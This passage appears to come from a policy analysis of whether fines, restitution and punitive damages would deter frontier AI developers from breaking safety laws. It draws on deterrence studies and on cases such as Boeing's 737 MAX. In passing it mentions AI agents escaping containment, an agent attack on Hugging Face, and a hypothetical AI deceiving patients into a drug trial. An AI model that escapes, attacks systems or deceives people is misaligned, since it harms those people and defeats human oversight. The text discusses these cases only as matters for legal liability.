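Research on workplace safety also indicates that penalties matter, though less firmly. *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* (Tompa and colleagues, 2016) searched 11,947 publications and kept 43 studies. According to the Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research organisation, it found strong evidence that inspections leading to penalties reduce injuries, and weaker evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. An earlier review of research from 1970 to 2003 also found strong evidence that penalties reduce how often or how badly workers are hurt.

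This resembles the result for paper mills, where orders without a fine had no detectable effect. But penalised workplaces are hard to compare with those that passed inspection, because inspectors penalise workplaces where they find something wrong, and these have more room to improve. If injuries fall from ten to seven at a penalised factory and stay at two at a factory that passed its inspection, the penalty may not be the only reason for the difference.

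Reviewers who apply stricter standards are less confident. *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, a 2013 review for Cochrane, the network best known for reviewing medical treatments, rated the evidence low or very low in quality. It concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not in the short term and that the effect of fines is uncertain, and it called for randomised trials. The two reviews don't strictly contradict each other, because studies can agree on a result and all share the same weakness.

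Workplace injuries are also a poorer test of fines without reputational loss, because the victims are employees, who deal with the company directly. A dangerous factory may have to pay higher wages or lose its best workers, so even if penalties reduce injuries, part of the effect may come from what staff learn about their employer.

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson et al., 2014) and *What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) pooled earlier studies of corporate crime in general and found that punishment alone had no reliable effect. Combinations of measures, such as regular inspections together with penalties and advice, worked better. The underlying studies vary greatly in quality, and official records of corporate crime partly reflect how hard the authorities looked for it.

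These reviews can be reconciled with the paper mill findings. The mills already reported every month and were inspected about once a year, so Shimshack and Ward measured the effect of combining a fine with regular monitoring. They did not test what happens when a state passes a law with fines in it and does nothing else.

John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found even less support for deterrence in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991). They interviewed chief executives of Australian nursing homes about their perceived chance of being caught and the punishment they expected, then compared the answers with the homes' compliance with the law. Executives who expected severe punishment did not run more compliant homes. Only the perceived chance that the government would detect a violation had some connection with compliance.

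Executives' fear of punishment may result from their conduct as well as influence it. The manager of a badly run nursing home may fear punishment because inspectors have already been there twice, while the manager of a good home hardly thinks about it. This would hide a deterrent effect in the data. Even so, the study is a useful check on Becker's model, which assumes that the people in charge compare penalties with gains. Many of them may just be trying to run a decent home. *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, a survey that Shimshack co-wrote, similarly concludes that enforcement has important deterrent effects on polluters, but that deterrence can't explain everything they do.

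### How AI development compares

No study has tested whether fines change the conduct of AI developers. The best way to predict whether they would is to compare AI development with the settings where fines worked. The authorities monitored the paper mills often, breaches were easy to measure, compliance was usually cheap, and the same mills dealt with the same agency year after year.

Monitoring is much weaker for AI. A mill had to report its discharges every month, even if nothing had gone wrong. A frontier developer in California reports only the incidents it discovers, and no inspector routinely visits to look for others. The annual audits planned in Illinois are closer to the mills' yearly inspection. Employees who falsified a mill's figures also risked prison, while the state AI laws punish a false statement by fining the company.

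Some breaches of AI law, such as failing to publish a safety framework, are as easy to establish as a discharge of waste. Breaches of the framework itself are harder to establish. A mill can compare its own readings with the number in its permit, but the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about what OpenAI's framework meant and whether anyone could measure the ability in question. The evidence from mills is therefore of little use for predicting how companies respond to fines for breaking rules that are open to this kind of dispute, particularly when they write the rules themselves.

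The cost of compliance also depends on the duty. Publishing a framework is cheap, as many of the mills' repairs were, but delaying a release is expensive. The lowest estimate of the gain in the example of a week's head start was $3.7 million, about five times the $706,000 above which the EPA's penalties tended to fall short. Where skipping a test is worth millions, Atkinson's court cases are a better comparison than the mills, and they suggest that a developer could pay the fine and still profit from the violation.

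AI developers most resemble the mills in dealing repeatedly with the same few authorities. A handful of large developers each release new models several times a year, and they watch one another closely. None has been fined so far, so they also know very little about how tough the authorities will be. The whole industry could therefore learn from the first fine, as the mills did. Anthropic and Google, for example, might raise their estimates of their own chance of being fined if California fined OpenAI.

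But a regulator's reputation for toughness can raise only developers' estimate of the chance that they will have to pay, not the maximum fine. If the first fine under SB 53 raised that estimate from 20% to 60%, the expected penalty for one violation would rise from $200,000 to $600,000, still far below $3.7 million. The effect might also fade quickly. At the mills, it fell by more than half in the second year, and with so few developers, California might not have another case to bring by then.

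Because regulators deal with the same developers repeatedly, they can also fine repeat offenders more, as New York and Illinois will but California does not. Even steeply rising fines do little to deter a developer that expects one release to decide its future. If releasing a new model first could bring in $500 million, the threat of a heavier fine for the next violation gives the developer little reason to wait.

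## When a fine is treated as a price

In Becker's calculation, a fine is one more cost for a company to weigh against its gain. A fine can also change how people regard the act it punishes. If managers come to think the company may skip a safety test as long as it pays the fine, they could lose a non-financial reason to run the test.

### Prices and sanctions

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter defines a price as payment for something the law permits and a sanction as a penalty for something the law forbids. The charge at a parking meter is a price, while the fine for blocking a hospital entrance is a sanction, because paying it doesn't make blocking the entrance acceptable.

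Officials need to know how much harm an act causes to set a price on it, and they can then leave the decision to whoever wants to do it. A sanction instead requires them to know which conduct is acceptable, and it only has to be large enough to keep people from doing anything else. Cooter therefore favours sanctions when officials can identify the right conduct but can't measure the harm from departing from it. A skipped biological-weapons test fits that description fairly well, because regulators can be confident that a developer should run the test without knowing how much harm skipping it would do to the public.

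Cooter (1999) explains in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis* that a price and a penalty should be set at different amounts. If the law permits an act for a price, the payment should leave the victims no worse off, but if the law forbids the act, the payment should exceed the offender's gain. Suppose a developer gains $20 million from a violation that does $5 million of harm. A $5 million charge compensates the victims and leaves the developer $15 million ahead. That is enough if the law permits the act for a price, but if the law forbids it, the charge should be more than $20 million.

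California's SB 53 forbids a developer to break its own safety framework, but the maximum fine of $1 million can be far less than the developer gains by doing so. A developer could then treat the fine as a low price for breaking the framework.

### What a fine expresses

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965) that punishment differs from a mere penalty, such as a parking ticket, because it expresses condemnation. A court that punishes someone disowns the act on the community's behalf. The legal scholar Dan Kahan used this idea in *What Do Alternative Sanctions Mean?* (1996) to explain why Americans resist replacing prison with fines, even when the fines would hurt the offender as much as prison would. He argued that people see prison as clear condemnation but can see a fine as the price of the offence.

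Kahan's argument doesn't fit companies well, because no state can imprison one. People who are used to seeing companies fined may regard a very large fine as severe condemnation. Officials can also influence how people understand a payment. An attorney general could describe a $1 million payment as punishment for endangering the public, or accept the same amount in a settlement in which the developer admits nothing.

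Money is an imprecise way to express how serious a wrong is. Cooter cites research by Daniel Kahneman and Cass Sunstein in which people ranked wrongs consistently but attached inconsistent sums to them. American juries have awarded punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, ranging from 0.1 to 410,000 times the victim's compensation. So people told that a court fined a developer $1 million may not learn much about how bad the court thought the violation was, unless they know that $1 million was the maximum.

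### The day-care experiment

The best-known evidence that a fine can backfire comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In 1998 the two economists recorded how often parents collected their children late. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Twelve weeks later, the six centres dropped the fine.

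| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended, but most parents still came on time. The six centres had about 34 children each, so each handled roughly 170 collections a week, and about nine in ten were on time while the fine was in force.

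Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say they can't tell from their data which is right. One is that the fine gave parents information. The contract set a closing time but no penalty, so parents who were often late might have feared something worse, such as losing the child's place. When the centre charged 10 shekels, they concluded it would do nothing worse.

The other explanation is that the fine changed social norms. Parents had seen the teacher who stayed behind as doing them a favour, and they didn't want to abuse her kindness. Once her time had a price, they felt free to buy as much of it as they liked. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add that parents still thought of her time as a commodity.

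The fine was also small. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness, but they argue that tiny payments differ from large ones in the kind of effect they have, not just its strength. In another of their experiments, people received 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Those promised an extra tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra.

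The economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the day-care data. In a critique quoted by Econlib, he complained that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he had not been allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, then repeated the experiment at ten centres whose managers had agreed to let Rubinstein call them. Lateness rose under the fine again, and rose further when it ended. This time they recorded each family separately, and the increase was largest among families who had often been late before. If companies behaved the same way, a small fine would increase violations most at developers that already broke safety rules often. But this was a short, preliminary report by the same two economists, so it isn't an independent replication.

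Other researchers found the opposite when they described the day-care situation to online survey respondents. A fine made respondents less willing to be late, and they went back to their earlier answers when it ended. Fines also improved compliance in a similar survey about income tax. People may react differently to an imagined fine, but a French city that actually fined late parents also got the opposite result from Haifa's. Its fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. It had also consulted parents and explained that it was introducing the fine because lateness caused trouble for staff. Any of these differences could account for the result. SB 53's fine doesn't grow with a company's income, and the law doesn't create a licence that California could revoke.

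### From parents to companies

Relative to income, SB 53's maximum fine is even smaller than the Haifa fine. Ten shekels was about 0.18% of the average Israeli's gross monthly salary, while $1 million is about 0.026% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Late parents were also certain to be fined, while a developer that violates SB 53 may not be. If small fines are the ones people treat as prices, developers may well treat SB 53's fine as one.

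A fine can only weaken a norm that already exists. Parents at the Haifa daycares knew the teacher who had to stay late for them and may have felt guilty about it. A company's lawyers are used to comparing the costs of legal obligations and may never have thought of compliance as a favour to anyone, so a fine may have less goodwill to destroy. But several AI developers published safety frameworks before any law required them, and some of their staff presumably thought the promises mattered. A fine could weaken the norm for those people.

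The information explanation applies more directly to companies. A developer that doesn't know what the state can do might fear a ban, then relax after learning that the maximum fine is $1 million. California's suit against OpenAI should limit this effect, because it shows that a developer can also face claims under other laws.

What parents and paper mill managers learned from fines may also explain why the fines had opposite effects on them. In Gneezy and Rustichini's formal model, some day-care owners can expel a child and others can only impose a fine. Parents don't know which kind of owner they face, so they limit their lateness. An owner who responds with a fine reveals that she can do nothing worse, and lateness rises. The mill managers that Shimshack and Ward studied probably had a better idea of what penalties the authorities could impose, but were unsure whether the authorities would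 impose them. When a nearby mill was fined, managers learned that the authorities were willing to act.

The effect of the first fine on a frontier developer may depend on what developers expected beforehand. A $1 million fine should make them more careful if they expected California to do nothing, but it may make them less careful if they feared that the state would ask a court to block a release.

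Managers' own moral views matter too. For *Sanction Threats and Appeals to Morality* (1996), Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson gave business students and executives short invented stories about offences such as price-fixing and bribery, and asked how likely they would be to do what the manager in the story did. People who thought the act clearly wrong said they were unlikely to do it, and the threat of sanctions made little difference to their answers. Sanctions mattered more to people with weaker moral objections. The study measured what people said they would do, so it is limited evidence about real decisions at work.

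Paternoster and Simpson's study suggests that fines help most where conscience is weak, though a fine could still backfire. Suppose that 80 out of 100 managers refuse on principle to skip a safety test, and the other 20 skip it because doing so is profitable. A fine that deters half of those 20 cuts violations to 10. But if it also leads 20 of the principled managers to start weighing the fine against the profit, 40 managers now decide this way, half of them skip the test, and violations return to 20. In this example, the fine would increase violations only if more than a quarter of the principled managers changed their attitude. The study didn't test whether fines change attitudes in this way.

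Making a fine more clearly a moral judgment can cause a different problem. In *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006), Christine Parker examined how Australia's competition regulator enforced the law against cartels. Businesspeople who didn't accept that their conduct was morally serious resented heavy penalties and thought the regulator was treating them unfairly. Harsh punishment therefore risked losing the regulator the political support it needed, while lenient punishment confirmed the view that the offence was minor. Cooter similarly warns that using the law to express condemnation is riskier than using it only to raise the cost of an offence, because it can discredit the law.

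### The Berlin experiment

*Corporate Misconduct and Corporate Reputation*, a Freie Universität Berlin working paper by Drenkhahn, Raithel and Hock, tested whether the type of penalty affects what people think of a company. Its 185 American participants read about an invented ice-cream maker whose managers knowingly sold products contaminated with salmonella. More than 200 people needed hospital treatment. Every participant read that the company paid a $500,000 fine, and each also read about one of eight further penalties. They rated the company's reputation on seven-point scales before and after.

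| Penalty in addition to the fine | Average fall in reputation, in points |
|---|---|
| Disgorgement of $2 million | 1.2 |
| $2 million donation to a food bank | 1.3 |
| $2 million of advertising with an apology from the chief executive | 1.3 |
| Three-month ban on making and selling the product | 1.4 |
| Chief executive barred from the board | 1.6 |
| $2 million of restitution to hospitalised customers | 1.7 |
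| Community service for the chief executive | 1.9 |
| Prison for the chief executive | 2.0 |

Drenkhahn and colleagues classed the three penalties on the chief executive as non-financial and the other five as financial. Reputation fell less after the financial penalties, although the difference was statistically weak until the researchers adjusted for participants' first impressions of the company. After a financial penalty, participants were more willing to agree that the company deserved a second chance or had learned its lesson. But the stigma ratings, which covered whether the company was dangerous or cold-blooded, did not differ significantly between the two types of penalty.

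The experiment only partly supports Kahan's view. No participant read about a fine alone, so it can't show how much condemnation a fine carries by itself. Because every non-financial penalty fell on the chief executive, participants may have been reacting to the punishment of a person rather than to the absence of a payment. Each penalty also had only about 23 participants, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

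The company's reputation fell by more than a point whatever the penalty, probably because of what the company had done. It had harmed its own customers, so the experiment doesn't show how people would judge a developer that had endangered strangers.

### When a price is enough

Economists can reply that if the expected penalty equals the harm, as in Becker's approach, the company has the right incentive even if its managers feel no guilt. Condemnation is harder to adjust than a fine, can frighten companies away from useful work, and doesn't compensate anyone. If a developer publishes a document two days late because its staff were busy containing an escaped agent, a modest charge makes more sense than condemnation.

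Cooter accepts part of this argument. Even people who try to obey a rule have lapses, and he argues that making them compensate their victims gives them the right incentive to monitor themselves, but that deliberate wrongdoing calls for a larger penalty. On this view, a developer that missed a warning sign despite careful monitoring should pay for the damage, while one that noticed the sign and carried on should lose more than it gained. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escape, and under Cooter's approach the right penalty would depend a good deal on which it did.

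The reply also depends on the price matching the harm. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, so a developer with a one-in-five chance of paying it faces an expected fine of $200,000. That equals the expected harm from a violation that raises the chance of a $1 billion accident by one in 5,000. If a violation raises the chance by more than that, the expected fine is less than the expected harm.

A court can look up the value of a wrecked car, but Cooter points out that a parent may be unable to imagine any sum that would make up for a child's death. For such harms, he proposes calculating damages from the precautions that a community expects. If it expects a company to spend $100 to reduce the chance of a child's death by 0.0001, and a child dies because the company failed to do so, the company should owe $100 divided by 0.0001, or $1 million. This sum is just large enough to make the precaution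 worth taking; it doesn't measure the value of the child's life.

Suppose waiting for a test would cost a developer an expected $20 million, and the test would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 0.001. By the same method, the developer should owe $20 billion if it skips the test and the catastrophe happens. If the test would reduce the chance by only 0.0001, the developer should owe $200 billion, which it may be unable to pay. The method also needs an agreed standard of care, and frontier developers in the American states largely write their own.

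Another objection to pricing catastrophic risk is that the people exposed to it haven't agreed to it. Someone who wants a neighbour's golf clubs can offer to buy them, and the neighbour can refuse, but a developer can't negotiate with everyone its model might kill. A legislature can decide for them that some risks are unacceptable, but then it has to forbid the conduct and back the ban with something stronger than a charge the developer can afford.

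### Paperwork or moral obligation

Whether the AI laws set prices or sanctions depends partly on how legislators wrote them. Penalties for wrongdoing often rise with repetition and intent, whereas a shop doesn't charge more for a second purchase or consider the buyer's motives. By that standard, New York and Illinois treat violations more like wrongs because they triple the maximum penalty for later ones, and so does the EU because it fines providers only for intentional or negligent breaches. California sets the same maximum for a missing document as for a lie about catastrophic risk, although a court can order less for the milder violation. Illinois's daily charge for operating without a current disclosure statement looks most like a price, since a developer could treat it as a regular business expense.

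The people involved also seem to see the duties differently. Attorney General Bonta speaks of moral responsibility. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, OpenAI argued about what the wording required. A company that saw the duties as paperwork might respond that way, but so would almost any company's lawyers. OpenAI later asked California to require more monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with seeing the whole law as red tape, though it may also have wanted its rivals to bear the same costs.

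Whether people treat a fine as a price probably depends more on the duty than on the company. A safety researcher may regard testing a model for help with biological weapons as a moral obligation, and the 30-day deadline for publishing a revised framework as paperwork. Treating the fine for missing the deadline as a price does little harm, because publishing costs less than the fine. It is more dangerous to treat the fine for skipping the test that way, because the researcher's objection may be the main thing preventing an early release.

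Suppose an employee objects to a release as unsafe, and a product manager replies that the worst outcome is a $1 million fine, which the budget already covers. They may now argue about whether the release is worth $1 million, whereas before the law existed they would have argued about whether it was safe. But the law also lets her tell her colleagues that the release would be illegal. How much that helps her depends on whether they think a company should obey the law even when it can afford the fine.

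## Whether restitution deters better than a fine

Restitution grows with the damage a company does, so in that respect it should deter better than a fixed fine. A developer whose agents destroy $300 million worth of hospital records would owe $300 million in restitution, 300 times California's maximum fine for one violation. But restitution covers only losses that happen and that somebody can trace to the company.

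### When repaying the loss isn't enough

Suppose a company gains $100 million from a violation that costs other people $80 million, and there is a 50% chance that a court makes it pay. If it only has to repay the loss, it pays $40 million on average and keeps $60 million. Even if it were certain to pay, it would keep $20 million.

The usual correction is to multiply the payment by 1/p, as Becker did for fines. The legal scholar Richard Craswell calls this the "multiplier principle" in *Deterrence and Damages* (1999). In this example, p is one-half, so the company should pay twice the harm.

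| What the company pays if a court holds it liable | Expected payment | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution of the loss, $80 million | $40 million | $60 million |
| Disgorgement of the gain, $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Restitution multiplied by 1/p, $160 million | $80 million | $20 million |
| A payment of $200 million | $100 million | None |

Even with the multiplier, the company still profits because its gain is larger than the harm. Becker would accept that result, but if the law forbids the conduct outright, the payment has to exceed $200 million.

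When the harm is much larger than the gain, plain restitution can be enough. If the same violation cost other people $500 million, the company would expect to pay $250 million and would do better to comply. Restitution works badly when the loss is small, well hidden, or spread across many people. If a million customers each lose $20, few will sue, even though their losses total $20 million.

### Punitive damages

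American courts can apply a multiplier by adding punitive damages to compensation. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award these damages only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. On this view, a company whose factory explodes in public should pay for the damage, while one that secretly dumps waste should pay a multiple of it. Calandrillo (2012) adds that courts shouldn't require morally reprehensible conduct before awarding them, since a company can escape liability by luck as well as on purpose.

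In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil explains that American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution limits their ratio to compensation. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be acceptable. At nine to one, a company pays ten times the harm in total, enough to offset a chance of having to pay as low as 10%. Most European countries don't award punitive damages, so any payment beyond compensation there has to come from a fine.

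### Violations that harm nobody

If nobody has lost anything, restitution is zero whatever the multiplier. In the example of the week's head start, a developer gained about $44 million by skipping a test. Suppose that skipping it creates a 1% chance of a $1 billion accident, so in 99 cases out of 100 nobody has a claim. Even if the developer always paid in full after an accident, its expected restitution would be $10 million, less than a quarter of its gain. If it had only $300 million to pay with, the expected restitution would be $3 million.

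A fine can apply in all 100 cases, because the state only has to prove that the developer skipped the test. However, Weil points out that neither regulators nor developers yet know which precautions would make a powerful model safe, and that most of the relevant expertise is inside the companies. Liability for harm, unlike a fine for breaking a rule, gives a developer a reason to look for dangers that no rule mentions. A developer that expects to pay for any harm its model causes might even delay a release after passing every required test.

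### Weil's proposal for near misses

Weil wants to use liability against catastrophic risks as well, and in *Your AI Breaks It?* compares building frontier models to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law holds people who do these things strictly liable, meaning they pay for the harm even if they took reasonable care.

Strict liability alone wouldn't be enough, because some catastrophes would cost more than any developer or insurer could pay. Weil told Filan that insurance policies tend to have a maximum payout of around $10 billion. That would cover about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each, roughly the value that US regulators put on a life. He therefore proposes charging developers for the catastrophic risk when their systems cause a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

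His example is an AI system that can't honestly recruit enough patients for a drug trial, so it tricks people into joining. Some suffer severe side effects and sue. The developer would compensate them and also pay punitive damages for releasing a deceptive system that might have caused a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face resembles such a near miss, since similar agents could have attacked a hospital.

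Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk* gives a formula for the punitive damages, S, that each plaintiff should receive:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, based on what the developer knew or should have known at the time. CP is the plaintiff's loss and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the system, so CP/CT is the plaintiff's share. EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. EP is 1 if halving the expected injury also halves that risk, and 0.2 if it cuts the risk by only 10%. EA is the average of the same measure across all compensable harms.

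For example, suppose releasing the system carried a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, N is $1 billion. If the patients' losses total $20 million and one patient lost $2 million, she would receive 10% of N, or $100 million, in punitive damages. She would receive $200 million if the precautions that could have protected her were twice as effective against the catastrophe as the average.

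In this example the patients together receive $1 billion in punitive damages for $20 million of losses, a ratio of 50 to 1. The Supreme Court has not ruled out high ratios when a serious wrong causes little economic loss, but a developer would certainly appeal.

The patients would first have to establish liability. The law professor Ryan Calo says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that under current law, a court is unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if it sees AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, the patients would have to prove negligence, which is hard while the industry is still working out what reasonable care involves. But they might not need to explain how the model works. Another law professor, Anat Lior, told Axios that a court could infer fault just from a self-driving car running a red light.

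Estimating N is probably even harder. If one expert puts the chance of the catastrophe at one in 10,000 and another at one in 10 million, N is $1 billion by the first estimate and $1 million by the second. Weil replies that juries can be inaccurate as long as they aren't biased, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. But the average of those two amounts is about $500 million, and nearly all of it comes from the first expert's estimate. The expected payment would therefore depend heavily on which experts juries believed.

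Weil suggests testing the model to narrow the disagreement. For each route to a catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that the model could take it and the chance that it would. Adding up the expected harms gives a minimum for N, since evaluators will miss some routes.

The proposal also needs near misses to be common. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum. If that maximum is $10 billion, the limit is $10 trillion, or a million deaths. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit is $100 billion, or 10,000 deaths.

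Developers could make near misses rarer without making catastrophes less likely, for instance by training models to avoid small, visible harms. Weil concedes this in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He would give heavy weight to EP, so that a developer saves little by preventing injuries unrelated to the larger danger. Juries would then have to estimate EP too, which he admits is difficult.

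Even if all this worked, nobody could sue until somebody had suffered a loss. If a developer skips a biological-weapons test and nobody misuses the model, Weil's formula produces no payment. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) argues against the view of Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. But liability itself leaves a gap when a skipped test hurts nobody, and a fine is the more natural way to fill it.

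### How people react to paying compensation

Managers seem to mind compensation less than fines. In an online experiment, 202 American managers imagined running a wastewater company whose leaking pipe had killed C$100,000 worth of a fish farm's salmon. In the scenario, an agency ordered some to compensate the farm and others to pay a fine to the state, then invited them to make a final offer of how much they would pay.

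| Average response | Compensation | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Highest offer, in Canadian dollars | 131,949 | 119,953 |
| Fairness of the sanction, out of 5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Belief that paying would restore the company's reputation, out of 5 | 3.3 | 2.8 |

Managers in both groups were equally willing to take extra precautions. But nearly all of them said they were very willing, averaging about 4.6 out of 5, so the question could hardly have detected a difference. The leak was also an accident, and people who harm others deliberately may care less about making it up to them.

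Greater willingness to pay compensation doesn't mean that compensation deters better. It could help the state collect, since a company that accepts a payment as fair may be less likely to appeal for years. But if managers expect compensation to repair their reputation, they have less to fear from a violation. That expectation may be wrong, since restitution in the Berlin experiment showed no sign of protecting the ice-cream maker's reputation better than other payments did.

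In experiments by other researchers, participants could take money at the risk of a fine. Changing who collected the fine did not significantly affect how often participants took the money. This fits Becker's calculation, in which the recipient is irrelevant.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing paid a large fine and far larger compensation for the same offence. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Two Boeing pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes. In January 2021 Boeing accepted responsibility, and prosecutors agreed to defer a fraud charge for three years in return for $2.51 billion.

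| Payment | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $243.6 million | 10% |
| Compensation to airlines | $1,770 million | 70% |
| Fund for the victims' families | $500 million | 20% |

According to the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), the fine equalled what Boeing had saved by avoiding full flight-simulator training for pilots. Sentencing guidelines allowed up to twice that amount. Even if Boeing had been certain to pay the fine, it would only have broken even.

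The compensation was much larger, but Boeing would have paid most of it anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing will pay $2.5 billion to settle charge over plane* (2021) reports that the agreement let Boeing count its earlier payments to airlines, and that Boeing had set aside the whole $1.77 billion. Boeing expected the agreement to add $743.6 million to its costs, about 30% of the announced $2.5 billion.

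The airlines and families had claims only because the aircraft crashed. Suppose someone at Boeing had put the chance of such a disaster at 1% (an invented figure). The expected compensation would have been about $23 million, against a saving of $243.6 million. Boeing's total costs from the MAX were far higher, at an estimated $20 billion or more, according to Creamer Media's *Boeing settles 737 Max fraud charge with $2.5bn agreement*. But a 1% chance of losing $20 billion is an expected loss of $200 million, still less than the saving.

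In May 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to build an adequate programme to prevent fraud. *Boeing finalizes 737 MAX guilty plea deal, US outlines reasons* (Shepardson, Lampert and Prentice, 2024) reports that the company had allowed potentially risky work in its factories and had not ensured that important aircraft records were accurate. Boeing agreed to plead guilty and pay the maximum fine of $487.2 million, twice its gain, with credit for the half it had already paid. A judge rejected that deal in December 2024.

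A new agreement in May 2025 kept the fine but dropped the guilty plea. Boeing's *Form 8-K* (2025) lists another $444.5 million for the families and $455 million of spending on compliance, safety and quality. Under the new agreement, Boeing hires a consultant instead of having the independent monitor that the government would have chosen under the plea deal. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, and an appeals court rejected the families' challenges in 2026, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

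So the first agreement didn't get Boeing to do everything it had promised. The failure was limited, though. The department accused Boeing of weak compliance rather than of deceiving the FAA again, and acknowledged that the company had taken "considerable steps" to improve.

The case is also an imperfect test of payments without reputational loss, because Boeing's reputation suffered badly. Airlines couldn't fly the MAX for 20 months, and Boeing lost market share to Airbus. If Boeing had reformed completely, it would have been unclear whether the payments or the lost orders were responsible. Because it fell short despite both, the case gives little reason to think the payments would have worked better alone.

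### Anthropic's copyright settlement

In September 2025 Anthropic, a frontier developer, also agreed to compensate people it had wronged, though the case was not about safety. It agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion for downloading their books from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The judge had already ruled that training AI models on lawfully bought books was legal, so the settlement concerned the pirated copies.

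The sum was so large partly because American copyright law doesn't require owners of registered works to prove a loss. They can claim statutory damages of between $750 and $150,000 per work, depending on how deliberate the copying was. For 480,000 books, that is between $360 million and $72 billion. If Anthropic had bought one copy of each book at $20 (an invented price), it would have spent about $10 million. The settlement was about 150 times that. If a company saved only the price of the books, a penalty that size would be enough to deter it even if its chance of having to pay was one in 150. But Anthropic also saved time, which may have been worth much more.

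In the same week, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. The settlement was about 12% of the money raised and 0.8% of the valuation. It was also about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue and eleven times the EU's maximum fine for the company in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in as much as the settlement in less than two weeks.

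It is hard to say whether the payment changed Anthropic's conduct, because the company had begun buying and scanning printed books before the authors sued. The payment may have served more as a warning to other developers that had used pirated books.

A legislature could extend statutory damages to safety violations, letting people sue for a set sum without proving a loss. This would suit a false safety claim, because the developer's customers are easy to identify. It would work less well for a skipped biological-weapons test, because that puts almost everyone at risk and American federal courts generally dismiss suits by people who have suffered no concrete harm.

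## Why a large company may absorb the fine

States could make their fines a stronger deterrent by raising the maximum, but a company can't pay more than it has. That limit matters only for penalties far larger than California's $1 million. Authorities also often collect less than the law allows, and shareholders can adjust managers' pay so that a fine influences managers less than it should.

### Fines too large to pay

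In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed people and companies that lack the assets to pay for all the harm they might cause. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets runs a one-in-1,000 risk of a $50 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $50 million, but the developer can lose at most $1 billion, so its expected loss is $1 million. It wouldn't spend $10 million to remove the risk, although that would spare other people far more in expected losses.

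The legal scholar John Coffee described a related problem, the "deterrence trap", in *No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick* (1981). If a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime, and its chance of being caught is below 10%, no fine can deter it, because the fine would have to exceed the company's entire worth.

A developer may have too few assets for a fine to deter it, even if its violation harms nobody. Suppose a start-up with $1 billion in assets expects to gain $300 million by skipping a test and has a one-in-five chance of having to pay a fine. The fine would have to exceed $1.5 billion to deter it. Even a fine that took all its assets would cost it only $200 million on average, so the state could deter it only by raising the chance of payment above 30%.

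### Whether frontier developers could pay

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether frontier developers could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most a company can insure commercially. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could, since each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions. It was less clear that the start-ups could, since Anthropic's revenue was running at about $2 billion a year in mid-2025 and OpenAI had lost an estimated $5 billion in 2024.

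Those figures are already out of date. Anthropic took in $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so $20 billion was about five months' revenue. But it was about five years' operating income at that quarter's rate, so Anthropic would probably have had to borrow or sell shares to pay it.

A start-up's investors might refuse to help it pay a very large penalty. Its main assets are its algorithms, brand and staff, and California doesn't enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor. The penalty could therefore drive away the people the company's value depends on, leaving the state with little to collect.

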